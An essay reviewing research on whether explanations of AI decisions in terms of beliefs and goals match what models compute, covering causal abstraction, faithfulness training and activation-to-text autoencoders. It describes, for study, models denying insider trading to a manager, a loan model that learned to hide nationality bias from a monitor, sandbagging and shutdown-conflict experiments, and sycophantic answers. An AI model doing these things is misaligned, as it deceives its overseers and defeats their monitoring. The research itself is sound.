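A loan officer who turns someone down might say, "I thought your debts were too high for you to keep up the payments." US law requires the reason to relate to what the officer actually reviewed, but nobody expects evidence from the officer's brain. If a sentence like this could also be accurate about a model, a single explanation could give people the kind of reason they expect and still describe what caused the output. Whether it could be accurate depends on what counts as a belief or a goal.

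### What a chess computer wants

On Dennett's view, beliefs and goals are fairly easy to have. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, describes Dennett's three ways of predicting a system's behavior. On the physical stance, we use the laws of physics, which for a chess computer would mean following the electrons. On the design stance, we use knowledge of how the parts work, such as the program's code. On the intentional stance, we treat the computer as a player that knows the rules and wants to win. We can then rank the 20 or 30 legal moves from wise to foolish and expect the computer to play one of the top four. This is less precise than following the electrons but takes far less work.

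Dennett is content to say that a computer wants to win if that description yields plenty of useful predictions, even if no part of the computer corresponds to that desire. He sees little point in asking whether it literally has the goal.

Such a description can be uninformative, however. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, treat a system as something that receives inputs and produces outputs. An observer may attribute a goal and beliefs to it if its behaviour would be the best way to reach that goal in the world it supposedly believes in. They prove that every system has at least one such description, though it may be trivial. For example, if the supposed goal is equally likely to happen whatever the system does, any behaviour is optimal, so even a brick has such a description. In general, a system has many. They consider this a strength of their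 theory because they regard the stance as an observer's choice.

So describing a model as wanting something is evidence about the model only if the description predicts things that a plainer one would miss.

### The reason for which someone acted

The philosopher Donald Davidson distinguished having a reason to do something from doing it for that reason. Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant who is deep in debt and who once insulted the officer's brother. The debts would justify the refusal, but the grudge may have caused it. Someone who knew only about the debts could then predict the refusal correctly and still be wrong about its cause. According to Davidson, the officer acted for whichever reason causally explains the refusal. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) applies this distinction to claims that language models deceive people.

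If every applicant who has insulted the family also has high debts, the explanation "the officer refuses people with high debts" will predict these refusals perfectly. To tell the two reasons apart, you would have to see how the officer treats an applicant who has the same debts but has not insulted the family.

Davidson also saw that a belief and a desire can cause what someone does without being the reason they did it. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. He knows that letting go would do it, and this thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His belief and desire caused the fall, but he did not let go for that reason. Similarly, if researchers disturb one of a model's internal states and the output changes, that state affects the output, but it may not play the role described in the explanation.

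### Should machines explain themselves as officials do?

Zerilli argues that explanations in terms of beliefs and goals are often good enough for judging whether a machine's decision was justified. He notes that machines are taking over work from officials, whose explanations we already accept at this level. If a council bans tall buildings, for example, it is more useful to know that most members believed the ban would protect the area's recreational facilities than to see scans of their brains during the vote. Brains are at least as hard to understand as neural networks, so he thinks it makes little sense to hold the networks to a radically different standard.

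Zerilli requires the explanation to be brief enough to grasp and to let people predict the system's outputs at least as well as officials' reasons let them predict officials' decisions. One of his examples is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. He paraphrases its explanation as a belief that snow indicates a wolf. Anyone can see that this is a bad reason without knowing the network's weights. Snow was also the real cause of the classifier's outputs, so in this case the explanation is both familiar to people and faithful to what the model computed.

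Zerilli accepts that some decisions need a deeper explanation, such as when a system malfunctions or relies on a puzzling correlation. For example, a model might predict that pneumonia patients with asthma will recover better than others. This is probably because hospitals treat them more aggressively, and a doctor needs to know that before acting on the prediction.

The weak point in Zerilli's argument is its use of successful prediction to verify that the stated factors were really at work. His example of a risk model for prisoners shows why. The model receives criminal history and age, which are correlated with race, but not race itself. Zerilli says that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. It would reveal a pattern that matters, but a prisoner who took race to be the cause would ask the operator to stop using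 it. The operator could truthfully reply that the model never had, and the scores would stay the same.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

People's reasons are also less reliable than the comparison with officials suggests. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Qwen3-8B did much the same when it always picked the first show on a list and cited the show's popularity.

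Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour as an onlooker would, by inferring a plausible cause. In several studies, people who had only heard about an experiment guessed much the same influences as the participants reported.

People often lack reliable access to their own workings, so it is unfair to dismiss a model's explanations merely because the model lacks it too. But this shared limitation doesn't make anyone's explanation true. The shoppers were wrong about the stockings, and a manufacturer that changed its fabric because of their answers would have wasted its money. The study also doesn't show that human reasons are usually wrong, because Nisbett and Wilson examined influences that people would hardly suspect, and they accepted that people can be right when the real cause is obvious and plausible.

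Researchers studying a model can do better than ask it to explain itself. They can run it thousands of times on altered inputs and change its internal states, neither of which they can do with a shopper. They should therefore check a model's explanations, even though people's explanations can be wrong too.

### What people share and models may not

A listener who hears an official's reason can usually fill in the rest correctly because their minds are similar, but a reader has no such similarity to rely on when interpreting a model's reason.

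The comparison of models with animals in Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explains why this matters, though the paper does not discuss Zerilli. It accepts Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief predicts its behaviour. Desires, beliefs and actions are linked, so anyone who knows two of the three can make a good guess at the third. Observers have a fair idea of what animals want, which mostly concerns feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating, so they can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both the desires and the beliefs are uncertain, so many combinations would fit the same behaviour. It doesn't help much to say that the model wants to do well in training. Evolution favours animals that spread their genes, but an animal hunting for food isn't thinking about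 its genes, and a model may likewise not be thinking about doing well in training.

What a model seems to believe can also change with the prompt. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, and then had great difficulty getting the model to give up this identity. Asking it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. In other scenarios, such as one where Gemini played a secret service agent, telling it that it could stop roleplaying almost always made it return to its real identity. A prompt may change what a model treats as true or only lead it to play a role, and the resulting behavior can look the same.

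People often catch a liar by noticing that the liar's actions don't match their words. A chatbot that only talks gives observers no actions to compare with its words. If it contradicts itself, they have no obvious way to tell which statement reflects a belief. Smith and colleagues suggest that models which use tools and write software may be easier to study because observers can check their statements against their actions.

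This objection is weaker for the systems Zerilli had in mind, classifiers such as the one that scores prisoners. Their only goal is to assign a score, and he assumed they were too simple to have ulterior motives. A chatbot can take on many characters and aims, so anyone interpreting it has to assume much more. But a model that doesn't share our psychology might still have internal states that work like beliefs. We would have to test the computation itself to find out.

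### Testing a simple story against a network

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents a theory of when a simple account of a network is a faithful simplification and when it is a "just-so" story. A weather forecaster who blames a cold front for the rain leaves out the individual molecules, but the cold front is still a real cause. The main idea is that changing a variable in the simple account should have the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

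*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose someone proposes that the network first adds x and y, and then adds z to the result. The test could go like this:

1. Write the story as a small causal model, in which S = x + y and the output is S + z.
2. Choose a place in the network, L, that supposedly holds S.
3. Take two inputs, (1, 2, 3) and (4, 6, 8). In the story, start with the first input but give S the value it has for the second, which is 4 + 6 = 10. The story now gives 10 + 3 = 13.
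4. Do the same to the network. Run it on (4, 6, 8) and copy the activations at L. Then run it on (1, 2, 3), pasting the copied activations into L on the way.
5. Check whether the network also answers 13.

This swap is called an interchange intervention. The network's answer depends on what L really does:

| What L holds | How the network uses it | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | Adds z | 13 |
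| x + z | Adds y | 14 |
| y + z | Adds x | 15 |
| x + y | Not at all | 6 |

In the last case, a researcher could read x + y from L and wrongly conclude that the network relied on it. The swap reveals the mistake because the answer doesn't change. It also partly solves the problem of the climber, because damage to L might change the answer to almost anything, whereas the story predicts only 13.

One match could be luck, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy:

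accuracy = swaps where the network and the story give the same output / all swaps tested

An explanation that matches the network on 90 of 100 swaps scores 90%. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an explanation that scores 100% is an exact abstraction of the network, and one that scores lower is an approximate abstraction. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) measures faithfulness with this score, so faithfulness becomes a matter of degree.

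A variable in a causal explanation can be something like a belief, as well as a sum. Imagine a loan model that is thought to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay and to refuse anyone below a certain level. Researchers could copy the estimate from the model's run on a reliable applicant into its run on a doubtful one. Suppose the refusal then became an approval, the proposed interest rate fell, and the model no longer asked for a guarantor. The estimate would play much of the causal role that a belief about repayment plays in a loan officer. "The model refused you because it judged that you wouldn't repay" would then be causally true, and it would also give the kind of reason people expect.

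Such an explanation can also fail the test, as Claude's story about carrying the 1 would.

### When too many stories pass

Two papers show that passing this test may prove less than it seems to. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A circuit can compute XOR in more than one way. For instance, it can check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it can look for each of the two combinations in which only one input is true.

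Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on this network, and both matched it perfectly under interventions, each in several different places. They also started with the network instead of an algorithm, searching for parts that could compute XOR on their own. They again found many, each with several valid interpretations. The explanations differed in which steps led to the output or where those steps took place, not just in how much detail they gave.

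The experiment shows that an explanation can get a perfect score without being the only one that does. The networks were tiny, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in a large language model.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more general problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers need a translation between the network's activations and the variables in their explanation. Most use a linear translation, which, roughly, can rotate the activations but do little else. The definition of causal abstraction does not require the translation to be linear. Sutter and colleagues prove that, without this limit and under certain assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it.

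Two of the assumptions suggest why. Every layer must preserve all the information about the input and be able to produce every possible output. A powerful enough translation can then, in effect, recover the input, carry out the explanation's steps itself, and write back whatever activations produce the required answer, so the match reflects the translation more than the network.

The experiments went further than the proof by also using networks that could not do the task. In one experiment, a language model had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The explanation being tested had a variable for the order of the names. With a complex translation, it almost perfectly matched untrained models with random weights, which cannot have been tracking who gave what to whom.

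With a linear translation, the score rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. That makes the linear version look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify this intuition. There is also evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways, which a linear translation could miss. Sutter and colleagues call the choice of translation a dilemma, because a strict one may overlook real structure, but a looser one may lead researchers to see structure that the model doesn't have.

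Testing on new cases can help settle the matter. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complex translation on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy dropped sharply. A researcher who claims that a model has a certain belief should therefore commit to a simple translation first, test it on unfamiliar inputs, and run the same tests on rival explanations and an untrained network.

How much it matters whether an explanation is unique depends on what the competing explanations disagree about. Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic view on which an explanation only has to support prediction or control. That could be enough for a loan applicant if the competing explanations agree on what would reverse the refusal. It is less suitable for deciding whether to accuse a model of deception, because "the model made a mistake" and "the model meant to mislead me" may fit the same output but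 call for very different responses.

### A log of thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes that interpretability research explain AI systems through their beliefs, goals and other propositional attitudes. These are states directed at a proposition, such as believing that a customer is in debt or wanting a loan to be repaid. He challenges researchers to build a "thought logging" system, which would use facts about an AI's computation, and perhaps its surroundings, to list its attitudes over time.

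Reason logging could also record the reasons behind the attitudes, and mechanism logging could record the internal mechanisms responsible for them. Chalmers expects the reasons to help ordinary people and the mechanisms to help scientists. An applicant could then read "it believed that you had missed three payments" while an engineer examined the activations behind that entry.

The log differs from a reasoning trace because an outside system, not the model, would derive it from the computation. But deriving the log would require translating activations into attitudes, so the objections to causal abstraction would apply to it too. An entry could read naturally and still reflect the translation method more than the model. Chalmers calls the programme highly nontrivial, and says that even for humans such logs exist only piecemeal and are based largely on behaviour.

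### Water bird

The difference between an explanation that fits a model's behavior and one that identifies its cause is especially important when people accuse the model of lying or scheming. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned some sign language, saw a swan and signed "water bird", which looked like an invented phrase. Later the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded sessions with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long but only asked for an orange.

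Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in studies of AI. In one study, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did. They called this sandbagging, which means deliberately hiding an ability, but obedience explains it equally well. In other studies, a model wavers between an order to finish a task and an order to shut down, which sounds like a struggle for survival. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless cover story, such as which of two desserts to recommend. If the model wavers just as much, a desire to survive isn't needed to explain its behavior.

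They don't rule out scheming, and they accept that a behaviour may justify a description in terms of intentions. By their standard, a system deceives when it misleads someone with false information while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. A false statement alone can show that the system misled someone, but not that it had an accurate representation.

A reasoning trace that states an intention to deceive is stronger evidence. Smith and colleagues think such cases are generally unambiguous in current models, while Summerfield and colleagues call traces suggestive but warn against reading them literally. A trace that doesn't mention such an intention doesn't show that the model had none, since traces can leave out what influenced an answer.

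An apparent lie can also be an odd way of following instructions. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the right answer will help build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then said it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. A model that was trying to fool the user would be unlikely to admit this. It may instead have been combining a refusal with the instruction to answer with a single letter.

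### From a false answer to a motive

Shkolnikov begins with a system that tosses two coins. One determines whether the system says it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it says it will admit this. A quarter of the time, the result reads like a plan to cheat and cover it up, although no plan produced it. Shkolnikov then tests two language models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, for several ways their outputs could similarly mislead an observer.

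The simplest mistake is to treat a model's later report as evidence of an earlier intention. Shkolnikov asked two models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later which option it had chosen, each model gave answers that were spread over all ten across runs. The text before that question was the same in every run, so the model's state was also the same, and no run could have held a choice of its own. When the prompt specified the secret choice beforehand, both models recovered it in all 160 cases.

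Chance can also produce a false answer. A language model scores every possible next word, and the software then usually picks at random among the more likely ones. The software can therefore print "no" even when the model scored "yes" higher. Researchers have to look at the scores to find out which answer the model scored higher.

A model that favours a false answer may simply be wrong. It is being deceitful only if the prospect of misleading someone contributes to that preference. Shkolnikov tested this with a fictional trading system called Alpha, which acts on an inside tip and then has to tell its manager, Amy, whether it had one. In some versions Amy already knew about the tip, so a denial could not fool her. When she did not know, the preference for denying it was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. This is good evidence that Amy's knowledge affected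 the answer. However, the size of the effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones.

Shkolnikov also tested whether profit motivated the denials by telling Alpha to maximise its returns. If this goal had driven the denials, the instruction should have made them more common when denial saved money and less common when it cost money. With positively framed questions, the instruction increased Gemma's preference for denial by 12 points when denial saved the gains, but also by 3 points when denial gave them up. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. This pattern doesn't fit the explanation that Alpha lied to protect its profits, though anyone would find that explanation convincing. The result is exploratory because checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs fell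 below standard.

### Does it matter where the goal came from?

Before calling a model an agent, Shkolnikov also requires that the goal belong to the model itself. The experiments never met this condition. Giving Alpha a goal and circumstances that made concealment useful had much less effect than also telling it to conceal the tip, which raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Even where the prompt supplied no tactic, the models could have learned one from their training data. According to Shkolnikov, no existing experiment has shown that a deceptive goal originated in a model.

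This condition is stricter than Davidson's distinction requires. An employee who lies because the boss told them to still lies for a reason, and the instruction helps explain why. Similarly, a goal that comes from a prompt can be a real cause of a model's answer. The goal's origin matters for deciding whom to blame and whether the behaviour would continue under another prompt, but not for deciding whether the goal caused this answer.

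Smith and colleagues discuss a loan model whose behaviour can be explained in detail without settling whether it acted with intent. One copy summarised each application, and another copy read the summary and made the decision. Training rewarded them for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups in more critical language, which got past the monitor.

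The loan model may only have acquired a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities, even though the explanation "It hid its discrimination from the monitor" fits its behaviour well. Smith and colleagues compare such reflexes to a dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without thinking about what its owner will believe. Because the model's training was so narrow, they expect it works this way, but they say only further investigation could tell.

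A researcher could start by telling the model that nobody will monitor the summary, or that the monitor already knows the applicant's nationality. This should change the summaries if the model is planning to hide something, but probably not if it is acting on reflex. If the summaries do change, the researcher could look for an internal variable that represents what the monitor will notice, swap its value between runs, and check whether the wording changes accordingly on new applications.

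A refused applicant does not need to wait for the result. If changing only the nationality on the form makes the summary more favorable and reverses the decision, then nationality caused the refusal, whether or not the model was hiding anything.

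## What can be done when the two diverge?

A lender that discovers its model refuses people because of their nationality has to change the model, not just the letter explaining the refusal. In other cases the model is sound but its explanation misreports what it computed, or the explanation is accurate but the reader expects it to mean something else. Each of these problems has its own remedies, and all of them have drawbacks.

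### A model people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks developers should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes settings and build readable ones instead. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that a separate explanation can't match a model in every case, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and readers can't tell which cases those are.

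One of her examples is a short list of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for anyone else. On records from Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a complicated commercial system.

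The rules are the model, so stating them is a faithful explanation, though they need not seem plausible to people. Many people would object to a rule that predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, but they can object only because they can see the rule. Caruana and colleagues made use of this visibility in 2015 with a readable model of pneumonia risk. The misleading link between asthma and lower risk appeared as a separate term, which the developers could remove without rebuilding the rest of the model.

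Rudin argues that readable models usually lose little or no accuracy on tables of meaningful features, such as age or number of offences. She reasons that many different models often fit such data about equally well, so at least one is likely to be simple. Finding it can take a lot of computation and expert time. The argument is much weaker for free text, where no short list of rules comes close to the accuracy of a large language model.

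Some image and text networks are designed to be readable, but their readability can be superficial. One well-known type classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of its training images, and displays the matches. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021), Hoffmann and colleagues found that the network's measure of similarity could differ from a person's judgment. Even faint traces of image compression could lead to matches that made no sense to a viewer. The display accurately showed which parts the network had matched, but the idea that those parts looked alike was the viewer's own interpretation.

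### Penalising the wrong reasons

Developers can also keep an opaque network and train it not to use certain inputs. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced a way to do this in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). People mark the inputs that should not matter, and training adds a penalty for relying on them:

loss = prediction error + λ Σ (Aⱼ × gⱼ)²

Here Aⱼ is 1 if someone has marked input j as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, gⱼ is the output's gradient for that input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a loan model has a gradient of 2 for debts and 3 for the hour of application, and someone has marked only the hour as irrelevant. With λ at 1, the penalty is 3², or 9. Training can reduce it by making the model less sensitive to the hour. The penalty does not apply to debts.

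In one experiment, researchers added a grey patch to pictures of handwritten digits. The patch's shade indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network learned to rely on the patch and did badly on the test pictures. A network trained with the patches marked as irrelevant did far better.

Whether this method reduces accuracy therefore depends on the test data. If the test pictures had contained the same giveaway, the ordinary network would have scored very well, and the corrected one could not have beaten it by much. A developer who measures accuracy only on data with the same flaw may conclude that making a network rely on the right reasons lowers its accuracy.

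Marking a grey patch as irrelevant is fairly safe, but people often disagree about which words matter, so a developer who penalises every word that people did not highlight will also penalise good evidence.

A model can also satisfy the penalty while still using the information in the marked inputs. The penalty covers only small changes to those inputs around the training examples, so the model can pick up the same information from an unmarked input that is correlated with a marked one. Gradients can also be misleading in a more direct way. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), Wang and colleagues merged a text classifier with a second network whose gradients were much larger than the first's. The predictions barely changed, but the gradients now highlighted the wrong words. They did this on purpose, and ordinary training may never produce anything so extreme.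 Still, a developer should check the result by changing the inputs and rerunning the model, rather than by looking at the gradients, which training has just optimised.

### Training a model to admit what influenced it

If the behaviour has to stay as it is, developers can train the explanation instead. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this for reasoning traces, using planted hints:

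1. Add a hint to a question with two possible answers, such as a professor's supposed opinion.
2. Run the model with and without the hint to see whether the hint changes its answer.
3. Show a second model the trace and answer from the version with the hint, and have it predict the answer without the hint.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the first model rewrite its trace to state the hint's influence outright. Keep the rewrite only if the prediction then comes out right.
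5. Train the first model towards the traces that led to right predictions and away from those that did not.

They scored the traces in a way that also punishes false confessions:

score = √(share of real influences detected × (1 − false alarm rate))

A trace that attributed every answer to the hint would detect every real influence, but its false alarm rate would be 100%, so it would score zero. Claude Opus 4.8 would have scored zero in the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues because it cited the user's opinion for all 300 verdicts.

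The first model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influences that the second model could detect rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Asking for honesty worked less well. On exam questions, Qwen3-235B scored 25 points lower with the best of several prompts than it did after training.

The training does not stop a model from following hints. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut, which her husband had been saving, and says she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her and gave its own reasons. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut would typically count as wrong, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The answer is as sycophantic as before, but a reader can now see why the model gave it.

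However, the gains were narrow. When Hase and Potts used hints that an answer was wrong, such as a fake note in the code marking it incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%. With more varied changes to the questions, predictions improved by at most about two percentage points, and in two of four datasets the improvement came from more consistent answers, not better traces. The gains from training on hints did not carry over to these other changes. The method also lowered accuracy on the tasks themselves by one or two points, which Hase and Potts think developers could avoid by rewarding correct answers at the same time.

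In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained models on the results of experiments on the models' own workings. In one task, a copy of Qwen3-8B had to state whether removing a hint would change the original model's answer, and if so, to what. Before training, the copy got both parts right only 8.9% of the time, mostly because it hardly ever predicted a change. Training raised this to 83.4%. Llama-3.1-8B, a different model of similar size, reached only 58.1% with the same training. A harder task was to predict the effect of replacing some of the original model's activations with those from another input. The Qwen copy scored 64.0% on this task and Llama scored 54.1%.

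Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings, though an earlier test by Karvonen and colleagues had not found such access. Their more practical result is that a model can learn to report causes it would otherwise leave out. But it learns only the kinds of report that researchers can already check by experiment, and any flaw in those experiments becomes part of its training. Li and colleagues warn that when the stakes are high, people should always validate such reports with more rigorous methods.

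They also suggest the reverse, which is to train a model's behaviour to match its explanation. If the explanation is that the model ignores applicants' nationality, the model would be trained to ignore it. This would be attractive where the familiar explanation describes how the model ought to decide. They did not test the idea, and as with Ross's penalty, researchers would need to find out whether the model had really changed or only passed the checks.

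### Turning activations into English

Both methods need someone to choose which influences to test. Natural language autoencoders, which describe a network's activations in English, can bring up things nobody thought to ask about. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), one copy of the model receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. A shortened copy, the "reconstructor", then tries to rebuild the activation from the description.

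The researchers measure the match as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activation / error of always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average activation gives an error of 1 and the rebuilt activation has an error of 0.3, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. The FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

The descriptions have led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. According to the autoencoder, its activations represented the user as a Russian speaker long before the answer began. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language. In another case, Opus 4.6 gave 491 as the answer to a sum, although a rigged calculator had returned 492. The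 descriptions suggested that it had used an answer it worked out beforehand, and a graph of its features supported this.

Researchers can also test a description by editing it. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, the description suggested it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then wrote a line that fitted the edit, usually ending in "mouse" or "house".

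### Identifying a state without explaining it

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld illustrated their objection to this method with an imaginary description in two parts. One part lists the apologetic words that activate a state, and the other gives the state's purpose, which is to break bad news gently. A reader needs the purpose to understand what the state does, but the list of words may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, deleting the purpose, or replacing it with a claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class, would hardly change the score.

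They accept that edits like the one about the mouse can change what a model does. They think the edit shows that the word leads to the right region of the network, and that the experiment, not the quality of the reconstruction, provides the evidence about what the state does.

Several experiments support the criticism, although they test claims about the source text, which are easier to check than claims about the model's processing. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used the reconstructor to judge which of several descriptions belonged to an activation. It selected the right description over those of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim changed to a false one, it selected the original only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, this is hard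 to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing. Denamganaï also had to treat the autoencoder's original description as true, although such descriptions often contain errors.

The descriptions contain many false statements. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. For each one, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims in the descriptions. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The descriptions still contained enough useful information for another model, reading nothing else, to pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

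*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an autoencoder whose training began with deliberately false summaries written by Claude. The finished autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that started normally, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word matters a lot for rebuilding the activation. The experiment used a small, dated model. Claims from the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 were right much more often, but still only 64% of the time about themes and 24% about details.

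More training does not seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, while Lek and colleagues found in three smaller models that it rose as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. A description can therefore earn reward for ruling out possibilities even when it doesn't change the best single guess. Flow-NLA slowed the growth of false claims and kept most of the gain in useful information, but its reward still doesn't depend on whether a claim is true.

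*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) changes the model being described. Small components added during training reward the model for keeping chosen facts in a form that a simple test, called a probe, can read from its activations. People can then check the autoencoder's claims about those facts against the probe's reading. In a small language model trained this way, the probe ranked true claims above false ones in 96% of pairs, up from 82% without the training. When an adversary rewrote descriptions to make them false while keeping a good reconstruction score, the figure was 95% with this training and 51% without it. The training only slightly reduced the model's ability to predict text when the targets were well chosen. But developers have to choose the facts in advance, and a fact that is readable in a model's activations may not have affected its answer.

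### Checking the translation

Šekrst and Geld propose a way to test the explanatory claims in a description of an activation. Researchers edit a claim, then reconstruct the activation from both the original and the edited description. If the two reconstructions are the same, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim, and researchers should mark it as unverified. If they differ, researchers can apply the difference to the model and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

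An easier way to answer simple questions about inputs is to change the input and run the model again, which, as Karvonen and colleagues note, anyone with access to the model can do. Descriptions of activations are more useful for deciding which change to try. The test is hardest to carry out for hidden goals and deception, where a correct answer is most needed but usually unknown.

A similar problem arises when a language model rewrites an accurate technical explanation for lay readers. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that the model may read too much into the findings, leave some out or invent causes. For example, the technical explanation might show that debts added 30 points to an applicant's risk score and that applying at three in the morning added 25. The model could then write a letter stating that "your debts and your late application suggest financial stress". The original explanation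 contains nothing about stress, and the letter leaves out the size of each effect.

Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend restrictive prompts, a fixed structure for the output and a verification step. If that step only checks whether a program can recover the original record from the letter, it will catch the missing numbers but may miss the invented stress, the same weakness reconstruction has. A better check would also list every causal claim in the letter and look for each one in the record, though the letter could still be no more accurate than the record.

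### Changing what readers expect

Some accurate explanations mislead only because of how people present them. Anthropic announced its autoencoders under the heading "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The technical paper advises people to look for recurring themes rather than rely on single claims. Someone who reads only the announcement will probably expect too much from each sentence the autoencoders produce.

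Šekrst and Geld would put claims that identify a state and claims that explain it in separate fields, and label the explanations as hypotheses until they pass a test. They would also publish the error rate for claims that people can check, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for the rest. This would take little work and help careful readers. However, they have not tested whether ordinary readers would take this information into account, and labeling an explanation as a hypothesis does not help find the actual cause.

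A more ambitious approach is to teach people the concepts a model uses. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the chess study Orgad and colleagues cite, Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for patterns that separated its chosen lines of play from worse ones. They kept patterns that were unusual in human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried positions that illustrated these concepts and studied AlphaZero's moves, and all four did better on new positions afterward.

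The grandmasters learned from examples, without needing a familiar reason for each move. This approach addresses the gap between the model's concepts and people's by teaching people the model's concepts. But four players are too few to show how much of their improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice, and few readers of explanations have a grandmaster's skill or patience. The approach also assumes that the model's concepts are worth learning. AlphaZero's results make that a safe assumption in chess, but a model that scores loan applicants has no comparable record.

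In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim attribute part of the difficulty to a shortage of words. They argue that words like "fair" or "good" carry human meanings that may not fit what a model represents, and that people should coin new ones. To do this, they add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. In their demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of answers and another made answers more varied.

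One advantage of a new word is that people have no preconceptions about its meaning. In later work, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to define such words and tested the definitions by putting them into prompts in place of the words. Some definitions worked. They also found ordinary words that seemed unrelated to a concept but had much the same effect on the model, so a model may not use words the way people do. Controlling a model with a word is still different from understanding the model, and people have to learn each new word before it can explain anything to them.

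### The doctor and the appointment dates

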